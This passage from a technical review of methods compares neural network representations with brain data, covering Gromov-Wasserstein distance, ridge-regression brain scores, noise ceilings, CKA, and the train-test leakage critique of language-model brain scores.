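With entropic regularisation, the estimation error shrinks as 1/√n in any number of dimensions, but the constant in Zhang and colleagues' bound grows very fast as the regularisation strength ε shrinks. In 20 dimensions, making ε ten times smaller multiplies the main part of the bound by more than 10⁴⁹. The true error may be far smaller, and they say the bound could possibly be improved. However, the 1/√n rate applies to the regularised value, and neuroscientists usually drop the entropy term before reporting a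 result.

### When both systems see the same stimuli

All these rates assume that each system gets its own independent sample. In most comparisons of networks with brains, both systems respond to the same photographs, which makes the problem much easier. If the two systems assign exactly the same distances, GW is zero for any number of stimuli.

Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) proved in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* that when two models with identical distances encode the same randomly drawn data, the best coupling recovers the true pairs exactly. When the models encode independent samples, the coupling only approaches the correct alignment as the samples grow. They also aligned pairs of image models without using information about which representations came from the same image, and checked how often an image's own representation in the other model ranked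 first among those of 10,000 held-out images. For digits and clothing, it ranked first for at least 99% of images when the models were aligned using the same images, and for 72% to 99% when they were aligned using different ones.

Encoding the same images helped much less when the distances between those images differed from model to model. The high rates came from distances that Syrota and colleagues measured through each model's decoder, in terms of the pixels it produces. With ordinary Euclidean distances, models with different priors matched only 35% of digits and 68% of clothing images.

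Even when the network and the brain are shown the same stimuli, the GW distance computed from a sample can be wrong, and it is usually too low. Under the true labels, which match each stimulus to itself, the mismatch is an average over pairs of stimuli, and its error shrinks like 1/√n in any number of dimensions. GW searches for the matching with the lowest mismatch, so its value can't be higher than the mismatch under the true labels, but it can be lower if another matching fits chance agreements in the sample. So if the true labels are the best matching for the full set of stimuli, the sample's GW value is on average no higher than the full set's. Researchers can check for this by recomputing GW on random subsets of increasing size. If the value keeps rising as stimuli are added, the sample is too small.

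Less is known about the coupling itself, and so about matching rates. According to *Distributional Limit Theory for Optimal Transport* (2025), no one seems to have worked out how quickly GW couplings converge. Syrota and colleagues prove that they converge but give no convergence rate.

### Distances that bunch together

High-dimensional responses can make all stimuli almost equally far from each other, and adding more stimuli doesn't solve this problem. Suppose each stimulus evokes a response made of d independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1. The squared distance between two stimuli is then a sum of d independent terms, with a mean of 2d and a standard deviation of √(8d). The distance is therefore about √(2d), with a standard deviation of about 1. In 300 dimensions, nearly all distances lie between 22 and 27.

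Two systems whose distances are all nearly equal have nearly equal distance tables, even if they have nothing in common. To see what this does to GW, divide each system's distances by their mean. For any one-to-one matching, the GW sum is then, apart from a factor of 1 − 1/P for P stimuli,

sa² + sb² − 2 × r × sa × sb,

where sa and sb are the standard deviations of the rescaled distances and r is the correlation between matched distances. A random matching has an r of about 0. For Gaussian data s² is about 1/(2d), so two unrelated systems with the same d score about 1/d before any search, and the best matching scores lower still.

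| Dimensions | Mean distance | Standard deviation | Random matching, divided by mean | Random matching, divided by maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.95 | 0.36 | about 0.04 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 1.0 | 0.034 | about 0.01 |
| 300 | 24.5 | 1.0 | 0.0033 | about 0.002 |

A GW value of 0.003 would be excellent in 3 dimensions, where it requires a correlation of 0.99 between matched distances, but in 300 dimensions it requires only 0.1.

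Real responses have correlated columns, and for Gaussian data the effective dimensionality γ then replaces d. A high γ by itself gives regions and layers low GW values, so a ranking of layers by GW may simply be a ranking by γ.

Recording few neurons has the opposite effect, because it adds random differences between distances. If only 200 neurons are recorded from each of two identical regions with γ = 300, the measured γ falls to about 120 and the correlation under the true labels falls to 0.4, which gives a sum of 0.005. For two unrelated regions with γ = 300, the sum would be 0.003 or less if every neuron were recorded.

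### What rescaling does

Without rescaling, the GW sum mostly measures the difference between the two systems' average distances. For unrelated Gaussian systems with 30 and 300 dimensions, this difference contributes about 280 to the sum, while the spread of the distances contributes only 2.

Dividing by the mean removes the first part and leaves the bunching. The usual scaling from 0 to 1 divides by the maximum, because the diagonal is zero. The last column of the table gives rough values for this scaling with 300 stimuli. The largest distance is nearly three times the mean in 3 dimensions but only about 1.2 times the mean in 300. Dividing by the maximum instead of the mean therefore shrinks the low-dimensional value about eightfold and barely changes the high-dimensional one. The maximum also grows with the number of stimuli, so the value drifts as stimuli are added.

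Dividing by the maximum creates a new problem if the two systems differ in dimensionality. The mean distance becomes about 0.35 in the 3-dimensional system and 0.85 in the 300-dimensional one. This difference of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the GW sum for every one-to-one matching. The best matching stays the same, but the reported value is a poor measure of how much the shapes differ.

It is better to compare the value with that of a random one-to-one matching of the same two tables. When the rescaled distances have equal means and equal spreads, the ratio of the first value to the second is 1 − r, which doesn't shrink with dimensionality. The uniform coupling is a poor reference in high dimensions because it spreads each stimulus evenly over all those in the other table, so it sometimes compares a distance of about 1 with the zero distance of a stimulus to itself. With 300 stimuli in 300 dimensions,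 its value is 0.010, three times that of a random matching. A search could therefore return a value well below that reference without finding any real agreement.

Bunching also changes the effect of ε. As the differences between good and bad matchings shrink, a regularisation strength that gives a sharp coupling in 3 dimensions can give a blurred one in 300. Zhang and colleagues show that regularisation changes the GW value by at most a constant times ε log(1/ε). For ε = 0.001, ε log(1/ε) is about 0.007, which is more than the whole GW value for two unrelated 300-dimensional systems.

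### Missed solutions

A high GW value may mean that the two shapes differ or that the solver stopped at a local minimum and missed a good matching. The best matching can be counterintuitive even in simple cases. Zhang and colleagues examine an example with seven points on a line in each system. For some spacings, shifting every point along by one gives a better matching than keeping the points in order or reversing them.

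Houry and colleagues ran their solver from 500 random starting points to match two poses of a human body. They found 25 different local minima, most of which swapped body parts. The eight best minima accounted for 82% of the runs, and more runs ended at the correct alignment than at any other. Reaching the same solution from many starting points is therefore some evidence that it is correct, but the best minimum may be hard to reach in brain data.

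Syrota and colleagues had less success with GW alone. They sampled points from three clusters on a sphere, rotated the sphere for the second system, and tried to recover the rotation from independent samples. In every setting with up to 256 points, 4 to 8 of the 10 runs were off by more than 90 degrees. They then tried first matching points with similar lists of distances to all the others, since such points probably correspond. This matching problem is convex, so it has no bad local minima. Starting with this problem and gradually moving to the full GW problem eliminated the large errors in runs with at least 8 points.

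With brain data, we can also use the true labels to check the search, by computing the GW sum for the matching that pairs each stimulus with itself. If this sum is lower than the best value found, the search has failed and needs more starts. If it is higher, a different matching fits the distance tables better than the true one, and a better solver won't change that.

### Symmetric structures

Sometimes several matchings have the same lowest GW distance, so minimizing it cannot identify the correct one. For example, suppose 12 hues are spaced evenly around a circle, and the distance between two hues depends only on how far apart they are. Rotating the circle by any number of steps preserves every distance, and so does flipping it, so 24 matchings have a GW distance of zero and only one of them is correct. The average top-1 matching rate over all 24 is 1/12, which is the chance level. A search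 that starts from the uniform coupling stays there, because every possible match has the same score.

The matching rate can therefore be at chance even when the GW value is perfect. Comparing the best few couplings from the restarts can reveal this. If their GW values are nearly equal but they match different stimuli, the structure is symmetric or close to it.

Syrota and colleagues prove that the full distribution of stimuli determines the matching only if it has no symmetry. One small irregularity is enough to break an exact symmetry, and randomly drawn stimuli almost always contain such irregularities. So if both systems respond to the same random sample, the distances between its stimuli are enough to identify each one, even when the full distribution is symmetric. But experimenters often deliberately choose evenly spaced hues or grating angles, and such a set keeps its symmetry.

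Near-symmetry is more common and causes similar problems. A set of face photographs hardly changes if every photograph is flipped left to right. In 35 attempts to align models of faces from separate sets of photographs, GW alone failed 10 times, and starting from the easier problem fixed 3 of those failures. In all the failures, faces were matched to their mirror images, with success rates of 87% to 99% for the mirrored face and at most 11% for the true one. With real brain data, the difference between the true matching and its mirror image may well be smaller than the noise.

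### Measurement noise

Suppose independent noise with variance σ² affects each of Q channels. The squared distance between two different stimuli then rises by 2Qσ² on average, while the distance from a stimulus to itself stays at zero. Adding the same amount to every squared distance makes the distances more alike. Here is what happens to a near pair and a far pair when the noise adds 16:

| Brain data | Near pair | Far pair | Ratio |
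|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| One presentation | 4.1 | 5.0 | 1.2 |
| Responses averaged over 4 presentations | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Responses averaged over 16 presentations | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

Noise can raise or lower a GW value. In a comparison with a noiseless network, the spread sb of the brain's rescaled distances shrinks towards zero as noise in the brain data grows, and the GW sum approaches sa², the network's own contribution. The value therefore rises from zero to sa² if the network and the brain have the same shape, and falls to sa² from above if they are unrelated. In the limit, every one-to-one matching is equally good, so the matching rate drops to chance.

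Averaging the responses to repeated presentations before computing distances reduces both the constant shift and the random scatter, while averaging finished distance tables reduces only the scatter. Studies that combine people usually average the distance tables, because one person's voxels don't correspond to another's. With 16 people, the near and far pairs in the table would still have distances of about 4.1 and 5.0, but each value would be roughly four times more precise. This may be one reason why matching can fail for individuals but succeed for a group. However, the group table blurs any real differences between people and may not describe any one of them.

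Two presentations of each stimulus are enough to remove the constant shift, as they were for HSIC. The dot product of the difference between two stimuli's responses in the first presentation and the same difference in the second gives an estimate of their squared distance. Neuroscientists call this a cross-validated distance. The estimate can be negative and then has no real square root, so it suits GW on squared distances better than GW on plain distances.

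### No counterpart to the CKA corrections

As of late 2026, GW seems to have no correction comparable to those for CKA. Even unbiased distance estimates don't give an unbiased GW value. Squaring the difference between two estimates adds their error variances to the sum, and minimising over couplings then tends to select those in which the errors happen to agree. For a fixed matching, independent repeats could be used to correct the added variance. Averaging over pairs doesn't remove the bias from minimisation.

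The existing theory solves other problems. The debiased distance of Houry and colleagues removes only the bias from the entropy term. Rioux and colleagues derive how GW estimates vary around the true value and a test of whether two systems have the same shape. Both results assume repeated draws from a fixed, finite list of points. That assumption suits their main application, random graphs with a fixed number of nodes, better than it suits a sample of photographs meant to represent all photographs.

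Han, Rigollet and Stepaniants (2023) come closest to addressing the problem of noisy tables in *Covariance alignment*. They prove that GW can match the features of two datasets, using only the features' covariances, about as well as any method can in the worst case. A kernel matrix can be read as a covariance table in which the stimuli are the features and the neurons are the samples, so their result gives some support for using GW to match stimuli from imperfect recordings. However, the result is only about the matching, and they don't provide a GW distance corrected for noise.

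A researcher can roughly estimate how much noise contributes by splitting the presentations into two halves, making a distance table for the brain from each half, and computing the GW sum between the two tables under the true labels. Without noise, this sum would be zero. If it is as large as the value between the brain and a network, the data are too noisy to tell that network from a perfect one.

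## What a regression-based brain score measures instead

Public benchmarks such as Brain-Score rank networks by how well a regression on their activity predicts brain responses to new stimuli. Unlike a high CKA, a high score of this kind doesn't require the network to arrange the stimuli as the brain does, because the regression can give some of the network's features more weight and discard others.

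### The steps of a brain score

1. Choose a layer of the network and collect its response matrix X.
2. Split the stimuli into a training set and a test set, usually in five different ways, so that every stimulus is in a test set once.
3. For each voxel, fit ridge regression on the training stimuli. This finds the weights w that minimise ‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖², where y holds the voxel's responses and α is a penalty on large weights.
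4. Predict the voxel's responses to the test stimuli and correlate the predictions with the measured responses.
5. Divide by the voxel's noise ceiling, the best correlation that any model could reach given the noise.
6. Average over voxels and people.

In Python:

```
import numpy as np
from sklearn.linear_model import RidgeCV
from sklearn.model_selection import GroupKFold

def brain_score(X, Y, groups, ceiling):      # rows are stimuli
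    scores = []
    for train, test in GroupKFold(5).split(X, groups=groups):
        ridge = RidgeCV(np.logspace(-2, 6, 20), alpha_per_target=True)
        P = ridge.fit(X[train], Y[train]).predict(X[test])
        scores.append([np.corrcoef(p, y)[0, 1] for p, y in zip(P.T, Y[test].T)])
    return np.mean(np.mean(scores, axis=0) / ceiling)
```

Stimuli with the same number in `groups` stay on the same side of every split. Unrelated photographs can each have their own number, but sentences from the same passage should share a number. `RidgeCV` chooses α by leaving out one training stimulus at a time, so choosing α for passages also requires grouped folds.

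*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) follows most of this procedure. It scores 162 vision models against electrode recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of two macaques that saw 22,248 photographs of objects. The researchers kept only electrodes with a reliability above 0.3, which left 157 of 320 in one animal and 141 of 256 in the other. They reduced each model to 50 dimensions before fitting the regression.

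Every step of the analysis affects the score. If researchers pick a network's best layer by its score on the test stimuli and report only that layer, the comparison favours deeper networks, as it does with CKA. The number of dimensions kept when reducing a layer also affects the score and the map of brain regions the model predicts. In *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026), descriptions of film scenes predicted responses in a limited set of regions when reduced to 64 dimensions. With 128 dimensions, the average score rose substantially and the prediction became significant across most of the cortex.

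The penalty α reduces overfitting. Without it, a layer with more units than training stimuli can fit the training responses perfectly, noise included, and may then predict new responses poorly. Ridge regression shrinks the weights most along directions where the network's training responses are small. If the responses along one of their main directions have a sum of squares s, the fit keeps s/(s + α) of the weight that direction would get without a penalty. With α = 10, a direction with s = 100 keeps 91% of its weight and one with s = 1 keeps 9%. The best α depends on the noise, which differs between voxels. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) chose α separately for each of 5,032 points on the cortical surface, using only training images.

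A correlation does not measure whether the predictions are too large or too small overall. Some studies instead report the share of variance explained, R². This is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the training mean, so R² is negative when the model does worse than the mean. Setting negative values to zero before averaging keeps a few very bad voxels from dominating the average, but it also gives voxels with no predictable signal a positive average.

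### Noise ceilings

Suppose a researcher shows every test stimulus several times, averages a voxel's responses over each half of the presentations, and finds that the two averages correlate at 0.5 across stimuli. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average over all presentations has a reliability of 2 × 0.5/(1 + 0.5) = 0.67, so 67% of its variance is signal. A model that predicted the signal perfectly would correlate with this average at √0.67 = 0.82, which is the noise ceiling.

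A raw correlation of 0.40 then becomes 0.40/0.82 = 0.49, or 0.16/0.67 = 0.24 as variance explained. Readers need to know which of the two a study reports. They also need to check that the ceiling and the test data are averaged over the same number of presentations, because a ceiling from 30 presentations is too high for responses to a single presentation.

Dividing by a small ceiling magnifies errors. For a voxel with a ceiling of 0.1, a chance correlation of 0.05 becomes 0.5, which is one reason to exclude unreliable voxels. Normalised scores can also exceed 1, since the ceiling is an estimate. Dividing by the ceiling corrects only for noise in the test responses. Noise in the training responses still makes the fitted weights less accurate, so a network with the right features can score below 1.

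### Two examples without noise

In the first example, four stimuli drive two model units equally strongly. Two brain neurons carry the same two features, but the second feature is ten times smaller.

| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.1 |

Regression without a penalty, fitted on any three stimuli, predicts both neurons' responses to the fourth exactly. It gives unit 1 a weight of 1 for neuron 1, and unit 2 a weight of 0.1 for neuron 2. CKA has no weights to adjust. The squared dot products between units and neurons add up to 4² + 0.4² = 16.16. The same sum is 32 for the model with itself and 16.0016 for the brain with itself, so naive CKA is 16.16/√(32 × 16.0016) = 0.71. The stimuli form a square in the model and a thin rectangle in the brain, and the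 GW distance also reflects this difference. With each system's distances divided by its largest distance, the GW distance is 0.11, compared with an average of 0.16 for random one-to-one matchings.

Suppose a model has 100 uncorrelated dimensions with equal variance, and the brain region's responses match only one of them. With enough training stimuli, the regression score is 1. The model's HSIC with itself is 100 times the brain region's, and the HSIC between the two equals the brain region's HSIC with itself, so CKA is 1/√100 = 0.10.

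Regression is useful for testing whether a layer contains the information in a region, or for choosing images that will drive a particular neuron, while CKA is more useful for testing whether the same features are prominent in the network and the brain. In the rectangle example, a little noise would hide the second feature from any area that reads the two neurons, but a later layer of the model could use both features equally well. In the 100-dimension example, CKA is low because the layer has 99 dimensions that the region lacks. These extra dimensions count against the model if the layer is supposed to model that region alone, but not if it is supposed to supply features for several regions.

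A regression score also depends on which system is used to predict the other. Predicting the 100-dimension model from the brain would explain only 1% of the model's variance. In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, Williams warns against treating predictive accuracy as similarity because network activity may predict a brain well without the reverse being true.

| | Brain score | CKA | GW distance |
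|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher fits | Weights from model units to each voxel | Nothing | A coupling between stimuli |
| Matched stimuli needed? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changes to the model that have no effect | Without a penalty, any invertible linear transformation and any shift; with ridge, rotations and shifts | Rotations, shifts, overall scaling | Rotations, shifts, relabelling of stimuli; overall scaling if distances are rescaled |
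| Symmetric? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Range | −1 to 1 for correlations; R² has no lower limit; dividing by the ceiling can push either above 1 | 0 to 1 if naive; −1 to 1 if stimulus-corrected | 0 upwards |
| Chance level | About 0, if test and training stimuli are independent | Above 0 if naive; 0 if stimulus-corrected | Depends on the distance tables; 1/P for the top-1 matching rate |
| Main source of bias | Leakage between training and test data; too few training stimuli | Far more columns than stimuli if naive, as Murphy and colleagues stress; unrecorded neurons | Too few stimuli; distances that bunch together; missed solutions |

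The two measures also have different invariances on the brain side. Multiplying one voxel's responses by ten changes CKA but not the brain score, because each voxel has equal weight in the average, whatever its variance. Rotating the brain's responses leaves CKA unchanged but can change the average score.

### Kernel measures as agreement between decoders

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) connects regression with CKA. Suppose someone assigns a random number to every stimulus, then trains one linear readout on the network and another on the brain to reproduce these numbers. The dot product of the two readouts' outputs measures how well they agree. Harvey and colleagues prove that if the training penalises only large weights, this agreement equals linear CKA once it is averaged over random assignments of numbers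 and normalised.

If the training penalises only large outputs, the result is instead a score from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which ignores all invertible linear transformations. Ridge regression combines the two penalties, so changing its strength moves the comparison from one measure to the other. For the square and the rectangle, the normalised agreement is:

| Ridge penalty, relative to the variance of unit 1 | Agreement between readouts |
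|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
| Very large | 0.71 |

The brain's readout can restore the shrunken feature with a large weight when the penalty is weak. A strong penalty prevents this, and the agreement approaches CKA.

A brain score differs in that its targets are the brain's own responses. Principal components show what this changes. Let λ(i) be the variance of the model's component i, μ(j) the variance of the brain's component j, and o(i,j) the squared correlation between them over the stimuli. Then

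- CKA = Σ λ(i) μ(j) o(i,j) / √(Σ λ(i)² × Σ μ(j)²)
- R² of unpenalised regression = Σ μ(j) o(i,j) / Σ μ(j).

The R² here pools the variance of all voxels and is computed on the stimuli used for fitting. CKA gives most weight to components that are strong in both systems, while regression weights them only by their strength in the brain. Adding components of any size to the model therefore doesn't lower its R².

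Harvey and colleagues' result assumes that the random targets are uncorrelated across stimuli and have equal variance. Under this assumption, distinguishing animals from vehicles counts no more than distinguishing two arbitrary halves of the photographs. A high CKA means that the two systems support similar readouts on average, but their readouts may still differ on the few tasks an animal needs.

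### Dimensionality and prediction error

The formula for R² leaves out the difficulty of learning weights from limited data. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, work out how this depends on the model's geometry. They split the model's kernel matrix into eigenvectors, each of which is a pattern over the stimuli with an eigenvalue λ(i). W(i) is the share of the brain's response variance that lies along pattern i. After training on p stimuli, the share of variance that the regression gets wrong is approximately

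error = Σ W(i) × E(i), with E(i) = c × (κ/(p × λ(i) + κ))².

The numbers c and κ are the same for all patterns and depend on the eigenvalues, the penalty and p. The regression learns the model's patterns with large eigenvalues from the fewest stimuli, so the error is low if most of the brain's variance lies along those patterns.

For the model with 100 equal dimensions and no penalty, the error after p training stimuli is 1 − p/100, so half of the variance is unpredicted after 50 stimuli and none after 100. If one dimension instead has a hundred times the variance of each of the others, the error after 50 stimuli is 0.02% when the brain uses the strong dimension and 51% when it uses a weak one. The model and its effective dimensionality are the same in both cases, so dimensionality alone can't determine the score.

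Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 516 layers from 32 vision networks, with recordings from four visual areas. Predicted and measured errors agreed almost perfectly for V4 and IT, where there were 3,200 images, and slightly less well for V1 and V2, where there were only 135.

They then calculated the error of hypothetical networks that combined one network's eigenvalues with another's W(i). Training lowers a network's error in IT almost entirely by changing W(i), because the trained network's patterns line up better with the brain. Substituting the untrained network's eigenvalues made little difference. In V1, however, early layers predicted better than late ones because of their eigenvalues.

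Studies disagree about whether higher-dimensional models predict the brain better. Elmoznino and Bonner reported in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality* that networks with higher effective dimensionality tend to predict visual cortex better. Canatar and colleagues, who also used macaque recordings, found no strong correlation between effective dimensionality and prediction error. Both findings can be true of the networks each study tested. Extra dimensions improve prediction if they contain something that the brain uses and a smaller model lacks. Otherwise, they make the useful dimensions harder to learn, as in the 100-dimension example. Which effect is larger depends on the set of networks, the regression penalty and the number of training stimuli.

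The formula also implies that the ranking of two models can change with the size of the training set. A model with the right features in weak directions scores lower than a cruder model when there are few stimuli, but can score higher when there are many.

### Equal scores from different dimensions

Averaging scores over voxels can hide a feature that the model lacks. Suppose a researcher records two voxels instead of the two neurons in the rectangle example. One voxel measures the sum of the neurons' responses, and the other measures the difference. A model with only the first feature still correlates with each voxel at 1/√1.01 = 0.995, so its score is almost perfect even though it can't distinguish A from B.

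Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, developed a method that can detect such gaps. They used fMRI data from eight people who each saw the same 515 photographs at least three times. For each visual region, they first predicted one half of a person's repeated responses from the other half to find which dimensions of the response were reproducible. Few dimensions were, and the first three accounted for 89% of the total weight. They then predicted the same region from a network or from another person's brain, and measured how fully the space spanned by these predictions covered the reproducible dimensions. A coverage of 1 means the predictions include all of the reproducible dimensions.

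Other people's brains covered 0.96 of the leading dimension and 0.87 of the first ten, weighted by reproducibility. This reference is more informative than a noise ceiling because it shows which parts of one person's response another person's brain can account for.

Nakamura and colleagues also compared trained networks with randomly initialised ones of the same architecture. In 29 pairs, the two networks had accuracies within 0.01 of each other, so accuracy alone would not have distinguished them. Coverage was 0.15 higher on average in the trained network. In 23 of these pairs, the difference in coverage was larger than 90% of the differences between human brains with equally similar accuracies.

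Coverage shows whether a dimension is present in the predictions, but not how accurately the predictions follow it on new images. The method also needs repeated presentations, and the results include only regions from V1 to V4. The results are still good evidence that there can be real differences between models with equal brain scores, because the gap remained when Nakamura and colleagues gave all fits the same number of dimensions.

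Another approach limits how many units the regression can use. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) selects a fixed number of model units for each neuron before fitting ridge regression. In V1, a random network came close to a trained one only when the regression could use hundreds of units. The trained network evidently has individual units that resemble V1 neurons more closely, a difference that regression on the full layer tends to hide.

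### Why model rankings disagree

The rectangle example is enough to reverse a ranking. Model A has both features at equal strength, and model B has only the first.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Brain score, averaged over the two neurons | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Brain score, averaged over the two mixed voxels | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Naive CKA, either recording | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| GW distance, either recording | 0.11 | 0.002 |

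Both rankings are valid. Model A ranks higher on prediction because it contains all of the brain's features. Model B ranks higher on CKA and GW because the second feature contributes only 1% of the brain's variance, so omitting it, as Model B does, distorts the geometry less than enlarging it tenfold, as Model A does.

The same thing happens with real models. Soni and colleagues reported in 2024 that different measures rank networks inconsistently against the brain, and *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) found the same across a wider range of neural and behavioural tests. A statement that one network is more brain-like than another is therefore incomplete unless it names the measure. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) describes choosing a measure as committing to what one cares about in the two systems.

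The measures capture different properties, so averaging their rankings wouldn't settle such a disagreement. Williams recommends reporting several measures, and Parra (2026) does this for language models and fMRI in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling et al., 2026) proposes a stricter test. Brain regions resemble one another to different degrees, and a model of one region should match that region's pattern of similarities to the others as well as score highly on the region itself. Networks with similar scores for single regions can differ on this test.

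A more basic objection is that a model may predict brain activity well using the wrong features. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) make this argument for IT recordings of the kind that Brain-Score uses. In *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) ask whether fitted scores can identify the model that generated the data.

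### Language models and the wrong split

The objection has been strongest in research on language. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues scored 43 language models on three brain datasets. GPT2-XL, a model trained to predict the next word, did best and reached 100% of the noise ceiling on one dataset. Models that were better at predicting the next word also had higher brain scores, which the researchers took as evidence that the brain predicts upcoming words. Untrained models also scored surprisingly well.

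Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, reanalysed the same datasets, focusing on fMRI responses to short passages, with one measurement per sentence. The earlier analysis had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentence 2 of a passage could be in the training set and sentence 3 in the test set. The fMRI signal drifts slowly, which makes responses to neighbouring sentences similar for reasons unrelated to language. A regression can use this similarity to predict the test responses if the model also represents neighbouring sentences similarly.

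To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features with no linguistic content. Each passage got its own block of numbers, with similar values for neighbouring sentences and nothing in common with other passages. With random splits, these features outscored GPT2-XL. In the dataset's two experiments, they accounted for 82% and 63% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. When the researchers held out whole passages instead, the features could predict nothing, by construction, and the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers roughly reversed, with correlations of −0.93 and −0.76 between the layers' scores under the two kinds of split.

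Holding out whole passages prevents the leak but doesn't show what the remaining score reflects. Feghhi and colleagues therefore added simple features one at a time and calculated how much of GPT2-XL's explained variance those features accounted for.

| Features | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position in the passage | 39% | 61% |
| + word embeddings that ignore context | 81% | 90% |
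| + the sense of each word | 86% | 93% |
| + syntax | 90% | 98% |

For an untrained GPT2-XL, length and position alone accounted for 98% and 100%, so its high score is not evidence that the architecture resembles the brain.

The trained model's results are harder to interpret because position in a passage is related to content. Opening sentences tend to introduce a topic, and a regression can't separate the effect of position from that of content. The 39% and 61% are therefore shares that length and position could explain but don't necessarily cause. The amounts are also small, since GPT2-XL explained only 3% to 4% of the raw variance in held-out passages.

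Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, extended the analysis to 44 models. When whole passages, sentences or stories were held out, models trained to predict the next word no longer consistently beat other models, and the link between next-word prediction and brain scores disappeared among models that use context. On all three datasets, models that use context still beat word embeddings that ignore it, as earlier work had found.

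The results also depended on how the researchers combined several words into one row of the response matrix. When they used the activations at the last token of each sentence in the passage dataset, 51% of comparisons significantly favoured models that read only from left to right over models that read in both directions. When they averaged or summed activations over the sentence, fewer than 10% did. The last token in a left-to-right model has access to everything before it, while a model that reads in both directions can spread the same information over all the tokens.

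### How far the criticism reaches

Nastase, a neuroscientist who reviewed an earlier version of the 2026 paper in *Open reviews* (2025), agreed that random splits were a serious error but warned against generalising, listing many studies that had held out continuous stretches of data or entire stories. He also noted that the three datasets are small and unusual, with five to ten people each and mostly short, isolated texts. Other researchers had found the link between next-word prediction and brain scores in larger datasets, including one with fMRI from 100 people. He also questioned some choices in the reanalysis, such as setting negative R² values to zero and standardising the features before splitting the data, which leaks information from the test set.

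The published paper limits its conclusions to the three datasets. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies on other datasets, and only one had used random splits. So the reanalysis overturns influential results on those three datasets, but the wider claim that better language models predict the brain better remains open and has some support.

The leak also occurs in other datasets. *LITcoder* (2025), a software library for such regressions, found much higher scores with random splits than with continuous held-out blocks on two fMRI datasets in which people listened to stories. Discarding the samples next to each block boundary lowered the scores further.

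Other data also support caution about what a score means. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) analysed fMRI from people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Language models predicted activity in all three languages but had no broad advantage over word embeddings that ignore context. Neither the predictability of words nor the dimensionality of the layers matched how scores changed from layer to layer.

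*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) reports that no language model passed a series of strict controls on three datasets. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive raw correlation. Most of them therefore had little apparent alignment for the controls to explain away.

CKA has no training set, but slow drift can inflate it too. If neighbouring sentences are similar in both the model and the brain, for whatever reason, pairs of those sentences raise the HSIC. The stimulus correction removes only pairs of a stimulus with itself. For passages or stories, a researcher would also have to leave out pairs of sentences from the same text, or at least check how much the score depends on them.

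## Testing a score against chance and against known answers

Even a corrected score can be misleading. It may come from a layer that scored highest by chance, reflect similarity that was already present in the images, or depend on a few unusual stimuli. Four checks catch most of these problems. They are listed in order of increasing effort, which is also the order in which to run them.

1. Shuffle the stimulus labels, and repeat any search over layers or regions inside each shuffle.
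2. Compare the brain with the images themselves and with an untrained network.
3. Leave out single stimuli and strong components, and see whether the score holds.
4. Replace the brain with a network, and see whether the analysis identifies it.

### Shuffling the labels

To find the chance level, keep the network's response matrix as it is, put the rows of the brain's matrix in random order and recompute the score, as Murphy and colleagues did with their fMRI data. After K shuffles, the p-value is

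p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

Adding the ones counts the real order as one of the possible orders, so p is never zero. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles, which makes 0.005 the smallest possible p-value. The shuffles take little computing time because each one only reorders the rows and columns of a kernel matrix that is already computed.

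Gröger and colleagues also convert the result into a calibrated score. They take the threshold τ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed and compute

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the score is below τ. In the experiment with 300 photographs, where random numbers have a naive CKA of 0.85, τ would also be about 0.85. A real score of 0.88 would then become 0.03/0.15 = 0.20.

Over all possible orders of P stimuli, the shuffled scores for stimulus-corrected CKA have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of exactly √(2/(P(P − 3))), whatever the data. The standard deviation is 0.0047 for 300 stimuli, so even a score of 0.01 would usually be significant. A low p-value therefore shows only that some relationship exists. Its size can be judged by comparing the score with the agreement between two animals or two people. The p-value still requires shuffling, because the shuffled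 scores are skewed when a few dimensions dominate. The neuron correction multiplies real and shuffled scores by the same factor, so it doesn't change the p-value.

The test assumes that any stimulus could have swapped places with any other. Sentences from the same passage violate this assumption, because slow drift makes neighbours similar. Shuffling single sentences destroys that similarity and makes the chance level too low. For such data, Gröger and colleagues advise restricted shuffles, such as moving whole passages while keeping their sentences in order. This works if the passages have equal lengths, but five passages have only 120 orders, so p can't fall below 1/120. Shuffling photographs only within their categories tests instead whether the agreement goes beyond the categories.

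### Repeating the search inside the shuffle

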